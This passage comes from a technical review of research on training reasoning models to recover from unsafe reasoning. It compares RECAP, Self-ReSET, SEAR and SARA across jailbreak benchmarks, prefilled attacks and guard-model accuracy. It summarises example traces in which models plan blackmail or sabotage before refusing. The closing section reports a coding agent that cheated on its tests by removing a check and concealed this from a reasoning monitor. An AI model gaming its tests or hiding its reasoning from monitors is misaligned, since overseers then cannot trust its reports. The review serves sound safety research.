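Another test made the models answer without writing any reasoning of their own. The 8B RECAP model gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the control. The 14B RECAP and control models scored 96.5% and 73.5%, respectively. These results are good for safety, but they complicate the account of how RECAP works. A model that writes no reasoning cannot have corrected any, so part of the protection must come from its readiness to refuse when it starts the answer. This is consistent with RECAP's reward, which does not score the reasoning trace, and with the objection from Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, that RECAP makes the answers safe but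 leaves much of the reasoning unsafe.

### Cost and limits

RECAP adds little to the length of responses. Across nine tests, the 14B RECAP model wrote an average of about 3% more tokens than the control. The largest relative increase was on StrongReject, from 371 tokens to 554, and most of that came from longer answers. Responses to GSM8K's school math problems shrank from 724 tokens to 579.

Peng and colleagues say that RECAP requires no additional training compute, which is true of the reinforcement learning itself because it uses the same number of prompts and attempts. Someone still has to prepare the openings by sampling up to five traces for each harmful request and fine-tuning an over-cautious model for the harmless ones. For 2,000 requests, this is a small job compared with the main training, which used 32 GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model.

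GPT-4o assigned nearly all the safety scores, and human ratings support them. Three people labelled 250 responses to StrongReject and WildJailbreak prompts, rating 92.8% of RECAP's and 82.0% of the control's as safe. GPT-4o, Granite Guardian and a Llama model all came within about one percentage point of these figures. Granite Guardian had supplied the training reward, so the RECAP model could have learned to exploit its errors, but the human ratings show no sign of this. The human check did not cover over-refusal, where the results vary most.

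There is less evidence on model size. Both trained models are distilled from R1, and the larger has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Both also resisted harmful requests poorly before training, which left a lot of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues, who later developed Self-ReSET, found that RECAP gained little or nothing over ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model may benefit less from another model's mistakes.

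## Learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning: Self-ReSET

RECAP's flawed openings stay the same throughout training, so a model may spend much of its practice on mistakes that it doesn't make or has stopped making. Self-ReSET, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, collects openings from the model's own reasoning while training is under way. (This is a different team from the one behind RealSafe-R1.)

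### The training loop

The method alternates between looking for failures and practising recovery from them:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 64 prompts.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of each reasoning trace. A label applies to the whole trace up to that token, and "controversial" counts as unsafe.
3. Two unsafe labels in a row mark the trace as a failure. A single unsafe label might be noise.
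4. The software cuts the failed trace at its first unsafe token and stores the opening with its prompt. The store holds 256 openings and discards the oldest first.
5. Stored openings become the starting points for new attempts, 16 for each opening. The model returns to fresh prompts only when the store is empty.

In the earlier example about a neighbour's email, the model might begin its trace with an objection, then suggest that the neighbour is ill and start to explain how people get into accounts. The guard would probably flag the explanation. The model would then write 16 continuations from that point.

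Each attempt, whether fresh or continued, earns a pass-or-fail reward for its final answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful and } y \text{ is safe,}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless and } y \text{ is safe and not a refusal,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A second guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, supplies the labels for this reward. The updates use the DAPO algorithm and apply only to what the model writes after the opening, as in RECAP.

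Attempts that begin from a stored opening never enter the store. Zhang and colleagues say they exclude these attempts to avoid feedback loops. The guard would immediately flag many of them because they begin with text it has already labelled unsafe. The same failures could then keep refilling the store, and the model would rarely return to fresh prompts.

The store holds only four batches, so an opening should usually be no more than a few updates old when the model trains on it. The guard checks for harmful content, not needless caution, so Self-ReSET has no counterpart to RECAP's over-cautious openings. Only the reward for harmless prompts discourages over-refusal.

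### Why the cut comes early

Cutting the reasoning at the first unsafe token stops the model before it has fully committed to helping. Zhang and colleagues say this makes recovery easier to learn, though they report no comparison with later cuts.

One reason to believe them is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. Suppose each of $G$ attempts has the same independent chance $p$ of being safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability of a mixed group as

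$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Before safety training, Qwen3-8B reached a safe answer from 7.5% of its unsafe traces when it continued from the first 50 tokens, but from only 2.8% when it continued from the complete trace. If every opening had the average chance of leading to a safe answer, a group of 16 attempts would include both safe and unsafe answers about 71% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second, so cutting the traces later would waste more of the training.

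Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured how quickly a reasoning trace becomes hard to repair. They let a model begin its reasoning, then handed the trace to a "teacher", a frozen copy of the same model instructed to refuse harmful requests. The teacher brought a steeply falling share of traces to a safe end as the untrained model's part grew longer. Liu and colleagues therefore limited training attempts to 128 tokens at first and allowed 1,024 once the teacher could bring at least 75% of traces of that length to a safe end. When they varied only the token limit on Qwen3-1.7B, average safety was 86.1% with this increase, 84.2% with a fixed limit of 128 tokens, and 82.8% with a fixed limit of 1,024.

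*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* supports the same conclusion without retraining. Its method monitors the model's reasoning and, when the reasoning turns harmful, adds a brief reminder to think safely. The reminder is needed only in the first few steps.

Peng and colleagues' results with RECAP seem to conflict with this, since 500-word openings worked better than 100-word ones. But many of the shorter openings may have ended before anything went wrong. Self-ReSET avoids that problem by cutting where the guard detects harm rather than at a fixed length.

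### Results on ordinary and disguised requests

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. All the prompts were direct requests, so the jailbreak tests measure how well the training carries over to disguised ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first five rows show safety scores, the XSTest row shows the share of requests the model did not refuse, and the last row shows math accuracy. Higher is better in every row.

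| Test | Before training | STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning without flawed openings | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 95.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 63.3 | 98.3 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| SafeUnlearning | 49.7 | 95.9 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Fortress | 48.9 | 72.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| XSTest | 98.8 | 87.6 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
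| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

Self-ReSET beats both RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning by 12 to 15 points on WildJailbreak and by more than 14 on Fortress. RECAP scores slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning on both benchmarks. Fine-tuning on STAR-1's idealised traces comes closer to Self-ReSET on Fortress than the other two reinforcement learning methods do, but it lowers the model's mathematics score by 14 points and makes it refuse more harmless requests.

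The gains are less consistent on the distilled models. For the 7B Qwen model, Self-ReSET scored 91.3 on WildJailbreak and RECAP scored 74.9. On HarmBench's plain requests, Self-ReSET scored 85.1, behind ordinary reinforcement learning (86.1), RECAP (86.9) and STAR-1 (92.4). For the 8B Llama model, it was slightly behind all three of these methods on StrongReject. Its 1.6-point lead over RECAP on WildJailbreak could be chance, since that test used 250 prompts. On Fortress, it led RECAP by 6 points.

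Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning benefit more from this kind of training, but three models are little evidence for a trend, and these three don't fit it well. On WildJailbreak, Self-ReSET's largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 21 points, for the 7B distilled model. The gain was 12 points for Qwen3-8B, the best of the three at mathematics.

### What the guard models miss

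Guard models decide both what Self-ReSET stores and what it rewards, so their errors can affect both. Zhang and colleagues tested the monitoring guard on 2,935 partial traces from WildJailbreak, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. When the guard flagged a trace as unsafe, GPT-4o agreed 94.2% of the time. But the guard missed 904 unsafe traces, about 35% of all the unsafe ones. If it regularly misses a certain kind of bad reasoning, the model gets no deliberate practice in recovering from it.

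The 94.2% figure is also less reassuring because nearly nine in ten of the test traces were unsafe. The published counts imply that only about 340 were safe, and the guard flagged 104 of those, or roughly 30%. Some were probably borderline, so the guard may raise fewer false alarms on clearly safe reasoning. Requiring five unsafe labels in a row instead of two only reduced false alarms from 104 to 81, and it raised missed unsafe traces to 990.

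A flawed guard may still be good enough for training, as Sel and colleagues found when they used a weaker critic.

Flawed guards are a bigger problem in evaluation. If the guard that supplied the rewards, or a closely related model, also scores the trained model, the harmful answers it misses count as successes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their main results by using Llama Guard 3 for safety and GPT-4o for refusals.

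The researchers were less careful when they tested whether Self-ReSET learns faster and from fewer prompts. They measured this with Qwen3Guard-Gen, the model that supplied the training rewards. Llama Guard 3 was not used in training, but it also has weaknesses, as *TRACE* showed.

### The recovery rate

As with AdvChain, a safety score alone cannot distinguish a model that rarely goes wrong from one that often does but recovers. If safe reasoning always leads to a safe answer, a model that goes wrong 10% of the time and never recovers scores 90%, and so does one that goes wrong half the time and recovers in 80% of those cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the recovery rate:

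$$R = \frac{\text{number of unsafe traces followed by a safe answer}}{\text{number of unsafe traces}}.$$

This tests recovery more directly because it excludes cases in which the reasoning never went wrong. On WildJailbreak and Fortress, Self-ReSET had a substantially higher recovery rate than the original models, ordinary reinforcement learning and RECAP. Zhang and colleagues give the values only in a chart.

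However, this measure relies on Qwen3Guard-Stream to decide which traces are unsafe. If it wrongly flags a safe trace, the safe answer that follows counts as a recovery. Suppose a model reasons unsafely on 20% of prompts and never recovers, and the guard makes errors as often as it did in the test above. The guard would correctly flag 13% of all traces and wrongly flag another 24%, so the model would appear to recover in about 65% of flagged traces. This bias grows as unsafe reasoning becomes rarer, so it favours the safest model in any comparison.

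### Continuing from the same unsafe reasoning

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by giving each version of a model unsafe traces to continue. They collected the traces on WildJailbreak and cut them at various lengths. The table shows how often each version reached a safe answer when given the first 50 tokens of a trace and when given the complete trace.

| Model and opening | Before training | Reinforcement learning without flawed openings | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
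|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B, 50 tokens | 13.7% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, complete | 8.4% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 39.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, 50 tokens | 17.9% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, complete | 13.0% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | 7.5% | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, complete | 2.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the traces as each model's own. However, all four versions of a model seem to have continued from the same set, since every percentage for Qwen3-8B is consistent with a total of 106 traces. The traces therefore probably came from the model before safety training. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures recovery from mistakes made before training rather than from those the trained model still makes.

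The best evidence that Self-ReSET teaches recovery is that Qwen3-8B gave a safe answer four times out of five even after a complete unsafe reasoning trace. Zhang and colleagues call the ability stable at all depths. That is true of Qwen3-8B, but the 7B distilled model's rate of safe answers fell from 74.8% to 39.7%.

RECAP gave Qwen3-8B almost no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning here, but it clearly helped the distilled Llama model. RECAP's openings came from the 7B distilled Qwen model. That model and the distilled Llama both learned from R1's output, so their mistakes may be more alike. Wu and colleagues had found a similar gap between practised and natural errors in their arithmetic experiment.

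In one example of recovery, a user asks for a puzzle in Italian whose solution is a way to mislead a breathalyser. The original Llama model spends its whole trace on the riddle and then describes a method. After Self-ReSET training, the model first calls the request concerning. It then drifts for only a couple of sentences, suggesting that the user may be a student interested in countermeasures, before it writes that the wording looks like a trick and refuses.

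In a second example, the trained model's reasoning never turns unsafe. Self-ReSET evidently prevents some mistakes and corrects others, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each model's reasoning turned unsafe, so the size of each effect is unknown.

They also tested reasoning that had been subtly misdirected, so that the danger was harder to notice. Before training, both distilled models failed every time.

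| Training | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed openings | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| RECAP | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5% | 37.0% |

Self-ReSET did far better than the other methods, but it still failed in more than three quarters of cases on one model and nearly two thirds on the other. Recovery depends on detecting that something is wrong, and a guard that detects only fairly explicit harm may supply few examples of subtler harm.

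### Whether the mistakes have to be the model's own

All these comparisons come from Self-ReSET's developers, who also had to rebuild RECAP because its code was not public. Their version used Self-ReSET's pass-or-fail reward and 3,000 prompts. It improved the 8B Llama model's WildJailbreak score by 5 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, while Peng and colleagues reported a gain of 16 points for the same model. The rebuilt version may have been weaker than the original, or the stronger baseline in the new tests may have left less room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues did give RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning six passes through the prompts and Self-ReSET only three, though replaying stored openings adds to Self-ReSET's training.

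The results for the 7B distilled Qwen model complicate the argument for on-policy errors. Self-ReSET beat the rebuilt RECAP by 16 points on WildJailbreak, but RECAP's harmful openings also came from that model, before training, so who wrote the openings cannot explain the gap. The gap could come from using up-to-date mistakes, from cutting the openings at the first unsafe token instead of after 500 words, or from the amount of practice. Keeping Self-ReSET's first set of openings throughout training would show how much the updating matters, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

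Other teams' results support on-policy practice more generally. Zhou and colleagues added RECAP-style flawed openings to their own reinforcement learning method. When the test supplied a flawed opening, this raised the share of an 8B model's traces that showed awareness of the danger from 62.9% to 75.1%. On ordinary prompts, where the models wrote all the reasoning, it made both the traces and the answers less safe.

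Sel and colleagues' experiments with chat models show that training on a model's own attempts is not always enough either. Across five models, reinforcement learning without a way to backtrack left attack success rates at 22% to 25% on plain harmful requests. Fine-tuning on inserted violations alone also fell well short of the full method. The models seem to have needed both a way to correct themselves and practice using it on their own text.

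*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. In its method, OPSA, a model writes its own reasoning while a frozen copy with safety guidance in its prompt supplies a target for each next token. This resembles DAgger, with the frozen copy as the expert. With matched data, OPSA balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed traces the model had generated beforehand. The gain was largest for the smallest models, at 8.85 points for the 1.5B distilled model. Since the fixed traces also came from the model itself, the benefit must come from training on what the model writes as it learns.

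### When a model's own attempts run out

Chen and colleagues found that in half of the groups in their GRPO tests, all eight responses were unsafe, so those groups gave the model no signal towards safety. Self-ReSET has the same limit when all 16 attempts from an opening fail.

Their remedy, Beacon, adds a supervised loss on a safe reference response for each harmful prompt. With Beacon, 2.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers to WildJailbreak prompts were unsafe, compared with 30.1% with plain GRPO. Beacon also changes the rewards and drops uninformative attempts, so the reference responses may account for only part of the difference. The result still suggests that on-policy training works better with some demonstrations mixed in.

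The opposite problem arises when a model rarely reasons unsafely, because Self-ReSET would then have few unsafe openings to store and would amount to little more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Such a model could still benefit from practice in recovery. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that most leading models seldom produced harmful reasoning on 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts, but when they did, the answer tended to become harmful too.

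Attacking the model harder can expose more failures. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several developers with Self-ReSET, applies the idea of learning from a model's own failures to prompts instead of reasoning traces. In each round, automated attackers look for prompts that defeat the current model, and an automated search tries different ways of training on them. The new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions, and doesn't refuse much more often.

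ReSI cut the average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, from 86.0% to 31.5% across four models. In the same test, the attack succeeded 56.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading commercial and open models. The scores measure only final safety, so they do not show whether the models learned to recover or went wrong less often.

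## Whether the reasoning itself must stay safe: SEAR, SARA and corrective intervention

A model may plan in its reasoning how to help with a harmful request and then refuse in its answer. Self-ReSET's recovery rate counts this as a success, but two teams drew opposite conclusions about it in 2026. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar deliberately trained a model to do this, because they think exploring harmful ideas helps it tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues classified this behaviour as a failure and trained models to recognise harm early in their reasoning.

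### A reward for harmful reasoning

Kim and Kumar compare safety reasoning with mathematical reasoning, in which a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and still reach the right answer. Most open models' traces stay safe even on harmful requests, so Kim and Kumar argue that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. Such a model may refuse an ambiguous request because one possible meaning is dangerous, without working out which meaning is more likely.

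Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), uses two rewards for each harmful request. OpenAI's moderation service scores a text for several kinds of harm, and $M$ is the highest of those scores, from 0 to 1. For a trace $z$ and an answer $y$, the rewards are

$$r_h(z) = \min(M(z),\, 0.3), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y).$$

Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5B model with GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the first reward rises with the harmfulness of the trace, but only up to 0.3, so a more extreme plan gets no extra reward beyond that cap. The second reward rises with the safety of the answer. For harmless prompts, a reward model and GPT-5-mini score only the answer's helpfulness.

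Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and gave the total to every token of the response. The answers soon became safe, but the traces kept getting more harmful, well beyond what the method needed. Harmful reasoning also spread to ordinary requests and made the answers to them less helpful. They attribute this to safe answers being much easier to learn than harmful reasoning. Once every answer in a group is equally safe, only the trace scores differ, so they alone determine the advantages.

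They then left out attempts whose answers were already maximally safe, and the traces instead became less harmful during training. The remaining answers could still improve, and safe answers in these models mostly follow safe reasoning, so updates that improved the answers also made the traces safer.

The version that worked gives each part of the response its own reward. On harmful requests, the reward for token $k$ is

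$$r_k = \begin{cases} r_h(z) & \text{if the token is in the trace,}\\ r_s(y) & \text{if the token is in the answer,}\end{cases}$$

and GRPO calculates separate advantages for the two parts. An attempt with an unusually harmless trace and a safe answer can then have its answer reinforced and its trace discouraged. With this change the traces became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

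However, because the trace and the answer are rewarded separately, the trace earns nothing for leading to a safe answer, and the answer's reward doesn't depend on the trace. A model could score well by writing a harmful plan and then refusing regardless of its reasoning. Kim and Kumar checked that the traces stayed relevant by asking a judge model to pick each trace's prompt from a list of ten, and the judge was always correct. This rules out generic toxic text, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

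### What SEAR achieved

Kim and Kumar use a single score that combines the share of attacks the model resists with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answers. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with the answer reward alone. The version that gave the summed reward to every token scored 0.910, despite its unstable training, so separating the rewards accounts for only about half of the gain.

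The score is the quadratic mean of the two measures, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which slightly favours models with uneven results. A model with 1.0 on one measure and 0.8 on the other gets 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both gets 0.900. Kim and Kumar show the two components only in a chart.

They also tested recovery directly by replacing the start of each trace with several harmful sentences from a Qwen3-4B model whose refusal behavior had been removed. The table shows how safe the final answers were on Fortress and on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

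| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Summed reward for every token, 1.5B | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer reward only, 1.5B | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.809 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |

SEAR and the model trained only on answers both beat Qwen models up to twenty times their size, so most of the advantage comes from safety training in general. The reward for harmful reasoning adds 3 to 5 points. The moderation service that scored these answers also supplied the training rewards, which may inflate the scores of all three 1.5B models.

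Kim and Kumar also built correction examples much like AdvChain's. The stripped-down Qwen model wrote the harmful reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the turn back to safety. They then fine-tuned the same starting model on these examples. They report that the fine-tuned model generalised less well than SEAR, especially against jailbreaks. They also describe it as "compliant but over-refuses", which is hard to interpret.

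One of SEAR's traces shows the kind of reasoning the method encourages. The model is given a guide to blackmailing someone with intimate images, and it works through the plan and suggests demands. It then writes that this is illegal and that it should refuse, but goes back to organising the threats before finally deciding to stop. In its answer, the model declines and suggests where a victim could get help.

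### Counting disagreement as a failure

Zhou and colleagues measure how often the trace and the answer disagree about safety. For $n$ responses, let $r_i$ be 1 if the trace counts as safe and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be the same for the answer. Their Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate, called the mismatch rate here, is

$$\mathrm{DSAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \neq s_i].$$

A trace counts as safe if a judge model finds at least one sentence that identifies the harm as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. It also counts as safe if a guard model classifies the whole trace as safe, which covers reasoning that avoids harm without naming it.

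The table gives the mismatch rate for five models on StrongReject and on 500 harmful SafeChain prompts. In the prefilled tests, the trace starts with a fixed one-sentence promise of a detailed plan, followed by 100 tokens from the 1.5B distilled model. DeepSeek distilled the 8B Qwen3 model from a later version of R1.

| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, prefilled | SafeChain | SafeChain, prefilled |
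|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 5.75% | 37.38% | 20.80% | 31.20% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 23.64% | 28.75% | 22.40% | 26.20% |
| Distilled Qwen3 8B | 2.56% | 33.23% | 15.00% | 34.40% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 26.20% | 25.56% | 20.20% | 22.00% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.00% | 1.60% | 5.80% | 10.80% |

Prefilling raised the rate in nine of the ten comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other, the 14B model on StrongReject. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had almost no mismatches on StrongReject but had some on SafeChain.

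Gemma's measured recovery depends heavily on how recovery is defined. After a harmful opening on StrongReject, 97.4% of its answers were safe, but at least 34.8% of its responses reached a safe answer after reasoning that never turned away from the harmful opening. RECAP's reward would count these responses as successes.

A model that reasons and answers harmfully every time has a mismatch rate of zero, so a low rate is not always good. The rate also doesn't measure how much harmful text a trace contains. SEAR's blackmail trace would probably count as safe because it includes a sentence in which the model decides to refuse. A model can therefore recover at any point in its trace without raising the rate, which rises only when the change comes in the answer.

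Three people judged 100 of the 14B model's responses to check the automatic labels. Their majority view agreed with the automatic label in 92 cases. Only 18 of the 100 responses were labelled as mismatches, too few to establish how reliable the mismatch label is.

### The word "deceptive"

Deceptive alignment usually means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing a different objective. A mismatch between reasoning and answer need not involve any objective or attempt to mislead. When a model writes out a harmful plan and then refuses, anyone who can read the trace can see the plan, and in the prefilled tests the plan began with text that the researchers supplied. Li and colleagues use more neutral terms, calling unsafe reasoning before a safer answer a "leak" and harmless-looking reasoning before an unsafe answer an "escape".

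Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on answers alone concentrates the model's ability to recognise harm at the answer stage, an explanation that does not require deception either. They compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts just before the reasoning trace and just before the answer. After they reduced the activations to two dimensions, the centres of the two groups were 8 to 19 units apart before the trace and 50 to 64 units apart before the answer.

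This explanation fits GPT-oss-20B poorly, because the model shows the same pattern (15 units, then 64) but has very few mismatches. To measure the second point, the researchers also made the models skip the reasoning trace. The result may therefore have more to do with answering without reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues had found makes distilled models much safer.

### A reward for recognising harm early

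Zhou and colleagues' training method is SARA, short for Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment. Like RECAP, it uses the DAPO algorithm and starts half of the training attempts from flawed openings, but it rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{trace}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

Granite Guardian scores the safety of the trace and the answer from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one where the reasoning identifies the harm and turns away from it. If no sentence does this, $k = N$ and the trace gets no credit.

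Suppose a 20-sentence trace has a safety score of 0.8 and its answer scores 0.9. If the model recognises the harm after 5 sentences, the reward is 0.75. If it takes 15 sentences, the reward falls to 0.55. If the model refuses without ever recognising the harm in its trace, the reward is 0.45. The reward is therefore higher for a late correction than for none, and highest when the model avoids the mistake or catches it at once.

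The next table compares SARA, RECAP and versions of both that had no flawed openings. Zhou and colleagues retrained RECAP on the same 2,000 prompts. "Recognises harm" is the share of traces with at least one sentence of the kind SARA rewards.

| Model and training | Prefilled StrongReject: recognises harm | Safe answer | Mismatch | SafeChain: recognises harm | Safe answer | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
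| 8B, before training | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 56.6% | 79.8% | 15.0% |
| 8B, RECAP without openings | 51.8% | 99.8% | 35.5% | 75.2% | 99.2% | 1.2% |
| 8B, RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% | 71.0% | 98.8% | 3.7% |
| 8B, SARA without openings | 62.9% | 92.1% | 22.0% | 89.0% | 97.8% | 2.0% |
| 8B, SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% | 72.8% | 95.4% | 3.6% |
| 14B, before training | 32.9% | 53.7% | 25.6% | 33.8% | 64.0% | 20.2% |
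| 14B, RECAP without openings | 53.7% | 92.7% | 34.5% | 81.6% | 96.6% | 5.4% |
| 14B, RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 19.5% | 75.8% | 96.6% | 4.2% |
| 14B, SARA without openings | 76.4% | 90.2% | 18.8% | 90.2% | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 15.3% | 80.4% | 95.0% | 5.4% |

After a harmful opening, recognition of the harm appears more often in SARA's traces than in RECAP's, by 17 points on the 8B model and 6 on the 14B model. However, SARA's answers score 2 to 3 points lower on safety. In one example, both models are given an opening that contains a plan to sabotage an airliner's navigation. The RECAP model continues planning to the end of its trace and then refuses, while the SARA model continues for about a sentence before objecting.

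Training with flawed openings lowers the share of SARA's traces that recognise harm on SafeChain's ordinary prompts, by 16 percentage points for the 8B model and 10 for the 14B model. For RECAP, the drops are 4 and 6 points. The models may get too little practice in starting their own reasoning, as Peng and colleagues suggested of RECAP. An operator who prevents users from prefilling the trace might do better to keep SARA's reward and drop the flawed openings.

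The same judge model supplied the recognition reward and produced the recognition figures, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other judges. On the 8B model's prefilled test, SARA scored 15 points higher than RECAP with one judge and 18 points higher with the other. On SafeChain, RECAP scored slightly higher with one of the two judges.

SARA gave little more protection than RECAP against H-CoT, a jailbreak that targets the model's reasoning. The 8B model gave safe answers 52% of the time after SARA and 50% after RECAP, and the 14B model scored 56% after both. Evidently, a model can get better at recognizing harm on one test without becoming much more resistant to other ways of manipulating its reasoning trace.

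### Replacing the step where the model starts to comply

In *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on RealSafe-R1, also trained for safe reasoning. They first tried rewarding safe traces, which worked poorly because a model's attempts at the same prompt were too alike. SARA's reward may partly avoid this problem, since two traces that both end in refusal can still differ in how early the harm is recognised.

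In the traces, a few critical steps, called safety triggers, often set the reasoning on a safe course. Other steps, called compliance cues, tend to come before unsafe continuations. Replacing a compliance cue with a safety trigger reliably made the reasoning safer.

Their method, Intervened Preference Optimization, turns this into training data. In the earlier example about a neighbour's email, the compliance step might be "In that case I could explain how people usually get into an account". The method would replace it with a trigger such as "The user wants to do this in secret, so I should not help". Preference training then makes the safer version more probable relative to the original. This contrast provides a training signal that the model's own attempts lack because they are so similar.

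Zhang, Ding and colleagues report excellent performance on reasoning tasks and harmfulness across traces and answers more than 30% lower than with the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning methods they compared. Like RECAP's headline figures, this is a relative change, so the absolute reduction depends on how harmful the other methods' outputs were.

The result provides less evidence about recovery than the word "corrective" suggests. When a trigger replaces the bad step, the preferred trace no longer contains that step. The model mainly learns to write a different step at that point, as with Mao and colleagues' Safety Recomposition, and gets little practice in recovering once it has started to comply.

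*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes using rewards for safe reasoning to train models with up to 671 billion parameters, and reports that reasoning safety improved significantly at that size as well as in small models.

### Who can read the harmful text

The most practical argument for keeping the reasoning safe is that somebody may read it. In an example from *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how to get around a drug test. The model described detailed strategies in its trace and then refused. Li and colleagues point out that a safeguard editing only the final answer would leave such text in place.

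Operators can avoid this by hiding the trace. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it. Like the reset token, this does not work for open models that people run themselves. But those people can also use versions with the refusals removed, and in Wu and colleagues' example, such a version of Qwen3-8B gave the instructions in its answer as well. The exposure argument is therefore strongest for services that show users the raw traces but don't let them alter the model's weights.

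This concern applies more strongly to SEAR than to RECAP because SEAR rewards harmful reasoning, while RECAP only tolerates it. The 0.3 cap limits a classifier's score, not how useful the text would be to a criminal. A calm, accurate set of instructions might score lower than an angry but useless threat.

### Considering a danger without planning it

Kim and Kumar would reply to the exposure argument that suppressing harmful reasoning causes over-refusal. But SARA's results suggest that rewarding early recognition of harm doesn't have to make a model refuse more, at least when training also includes harmless requests that look dangerous. The 8B model answered 88% of XSTest's harmless prompts after SARA and 76% after RECAP. On OR-Bench-hard, a harder test of over-refusal, the figures were 91% and 67%. The 14B model was slightly less helpful on OR-Bench-hard after SARA, at 97% compared with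 nearly 100% after RECAP.

No experiment compares SEAR and SARA on the same model, so harmful exploration might still reduce over-refusal further. But the argument for exploration requires only that the model consider a dangerous meaning, and SEAR's reward goes further than that. To answer a question about killing a Python process, a model may need to consider whether the user could mean violence, but it doesn't need to plan any. SEAR also applies its exploration reward only to harmful prompts, so the model gets no direct practice in exploring requests that turn out to be innocent. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploration might work better than following the most harmful path.

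### Reasoning as a record for monitors

Another objection to both SEAR and SARA is that rewarding a trace for how it looks may make it less informative. Developers use separate models, called monitors, to read traces and catch misbehaviour, and these monitors depend on the trace being a fair record of what led to the answer.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2025 work on a coding agent that cheated on its tests. The agent often stated its plans openly, and a GPT-4o monitor caught most of them by reading its reasoning. OpenAI then lowered the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged that reasoning. The agent cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one such case, the agent's reasoning discusses the program in neutral terms, and the agent then removes the check it was supposed to pass. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of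 this kind on the reasoning of advanced models.

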